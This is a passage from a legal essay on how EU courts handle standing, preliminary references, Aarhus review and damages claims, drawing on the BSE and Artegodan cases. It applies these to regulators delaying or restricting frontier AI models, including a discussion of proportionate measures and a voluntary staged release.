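Sweden waited 17 months for its judgment. Roger (2017) warned in the title of *Endocrine Disrupting Chemical Wars* that the court "May Need to Strike Back Later", and the Commission adopted the criteria in September 2017, almost four years late. A developer that plans to publish its weights in three weeks would have done so long before a judgment. Only an interim order could arrive in time, and to grant one, a judge would have to be willing to make the Commission use a discretionary power before anyone had decided whether the Commission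 had a duty to use it.

### National courts and environmental review

EU judges often tell people who lack standing to go to a national court, which can refer a question to the Court of Justice. The French activists in *Blaise* got a ruling on EU pesticide law this way, without satisfying *Plaumann*. *Fact or Fiction*, a case note on *Blaise*, explains that the legislature must give authorities a framework with enough information to assess the risks adequately. It criticises the Court for testing only the "general adequacy" of the regulation without applying this standard concretely.

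The claimant depends on the national judge to refer the question of validity. The Court of First Instance's annual report describes *Danzer* (2006), in which Austrian courts had refused to refer a question about the validity of two company-law directives. The claimants then sought damages from the Council for the penalties they had paid. The Court of First Instance held that a reference was the proper route, and that it was "entirely irrelevant" that the national courts had refused to make one.

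The Court of Justice held in *T. Port* (1996) that a national court cannot use a reference to establish that an EU institution has failed to act, because the treaty provides no such procedure. This makes a reference much less useful for frontier AI, where the complaint is likely to be that the Commission did nothing. A reference is more promising in a negligence case against a developer, where the national judge could ask what Article 55 requires and whether precaution affects the answer.

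Environmental groups can avoid the *Plaumann* test. Under the Aarhus Regulation of 2006, a qualifying group can ask an EU institution to review an administrative act, or a failure to adopt one, that it believes breaches environmental law. If the institution rejects the request, the group can challenge the reply in the General Court. Since 2023, citizens have also been able to use the procedure, for example if 4,000 people from at least five member states support the request.

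The procedure probably excludes most disputes about AI, because the claimant has to identify a breach of environmental law. That term is defined fairly broadly, as any EU legislation that contributes to the treaty's environmental aims, which include protecting human health. In *TestBioTech* (2018) the General Court applied the definition to health concerns about genetically modified soybeans, but that case concerned organisms that grow in the natural environment. A claimant could point out that Article 1 of the AI Act mentions environmental protection, though this would help more with a complaint about a model's excessive electricity use than with one about its ability to shut down a hospital.

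### Two failed claims for damages

People who could not meet the standing rules can still seek damages, but the conditions are demanding. The institution must have committed a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to give rights to individuals, and the breach must have directly caused the loss. Two cases illustrate these conditions, one involving an authority accused of acting too late and the other an authority accused of acting wrongly.

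The first came from the BSE crisis. Relatives of five people who had died in France of the human form of the disease sued the Council and the Commission. In 2003 they accused the institutions of misusing their powers, according to Agence Europe's *Families of victims who died from BSE contamination demand compensation* (2003). The Court of First Instance rejected their claim, *É.R. and Others*, in December 2006, on the same day that it rejected a claim by Spanish cattle breeders.

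Both claims failed on causation. The Court of First Instance explains in its report for 2006 that judges must start from what the institutions should have done given the science of the time. When the complaint is about inaction, it is "particularly necessary to be certain" that the inaction caused the damage. The families had not shown that adopting the measures, or adopting them sooner, would have prevented the deaths. Proving this is close to impossible for a disease that takes years to appear, because nobody can tell which meal infected the patient.

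The drug company Artegodan had no such difficulty, because it had plainly lost about 20 months of sales through the unlawful withdrawal. It claimed €1,430,821.36 plus interest, and the cost of regaining its market position.

In *Artegodan GmbH v European Commission* (2010), the General Court of the European Union held that an unlawful decision is not enough on its own to justify damages. The court asked whether an authority "exercising ordinary care and diligence" would have made the same mistake. It found the Commission's error excusable because the law on withdrawing medicines was imprecise, there was no precedent, and the Commission had been trying to protect public health. It added that a drug company should expect the possibility of a withdrawal as part of its business.

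Artegodan argued that health takes priority over a company's profits partly because money can make up for lost profits later, so a court that then refuses the money imposes a "double penalty". The complaint is fair, because it is not obvious why one company should pay for a precaution that benefits everybody. But a three-month delay could cost a leading AI developer hundreds of millions of euros, and an AI Office that had to pay such sums whenever it made an honest mistake would rarely order a delay.

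The company appealed and lost again. In *Artegodan GmbH v European Commission* (2012), the Court of Justice corrected the General Court, holding that a breach of the rules on who has power to act can lead to liability if the institution also breaches a rule that protects individuals. The Court found no breach of a rule protecting individuals, because the withdrawal had met the conditions in the medicines legislation. The Commission therefore owed the company nothing, even though it had lacked the power to make the withdrawal.

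Damages are therefore a weak deterrent for a regulator, whether it acts or does nothing. This is partly deliberate, since the General Court said the high threshold for liability exists so that fear of paying damages does not stop institutions from using their powers in the general interest. The threshold makes a precautionary delay easier to order, but it gives equal protection to a regulator that does nothing.

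A regulator's other incentives favour waiting. A developer can have an unlawful decision to delay its model annulled. The victims of a late decision may be unable to sue, and if they can, they must prove what would have happened had the regulator acted sooner. A regulator that wanted to stay out of court would usually leave the model alone. Public anger after a disaster would push it to act, but too late to prevent that disaster.

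Causation might be easier to prove for AI than it was for BSE. If an attacker used a model on the developer's servers, the logs could show how the model helped, and a court might find that a timely order would have prevented the attack. If the developer had published the model's weights, there might be no logs. The victims would also need a rule that gives them rights. In *Peter Paul* (2004), depositors who lost money in a failed German bank argued that regulators had supervised it badly, and the Court of Justice held that the EU's banking directives gave them no right to proper supervision. A court could read the AI Act the same way.

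### Measures short of a ban

An authority that acts must choose the mildest measure that would protect people well enough, however the dispute reaches court. For an AI model, the options range from light to severe.

| Measure | Where it would probably be enough | Where it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Further testing | The doubt is about what the model can do, and nobody outside has it yet | The developer releases the model while the tests continue |
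| Staged access | Vetted users get most of the benefit and can report problems | Somebody steals the model, or the vetting misses an attacker |
| Restricting an ability | The danger comes from one ability that the developer can block | Users can remove the block |
| Delay | The time will produce a repair or better evidence | The same danger will exist when the delay ends |
| Withdrawal | The model runs on the developer's servers and milder measures have not worked | Copies of the weights are already in circulation |

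An authority need not try these measures in order. Access can't be staged once a model's weights are published, so if publication is close, a delay may be the mildest measure that works. If the developer plans only to sell access through its own servers, a court would want to know why blocking the dangerous answers was not enough.

Anthropic voluntarily took one of the middle options in April 2026, when it announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. An attacker could use the same skill to break into computers, so Anthropic decided against a general release. It gave access to Apple, Google, Microsoft and other organisations that maintain widely used software, so they could find and repair flaws before attackers had comparable tools.

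The decision is useful evidence on proportionality. A regulator could cite it to show that a leading developer can restrict a powerful model and still put it to good use, and a developer facing a complete ban could cite it to show that a milder measure was available. It is poor evidence of a legal duty, because Anthropic acted voluntarily and could have changed its mind. The arrangement also gave the companies that Anthropic selected an advantage over those it left out. An authority that ordered staged access would need objective criteria for choosing users, because its measures must not discriminate. A hospital or small software firm that it excluded might have a good case for annulment.
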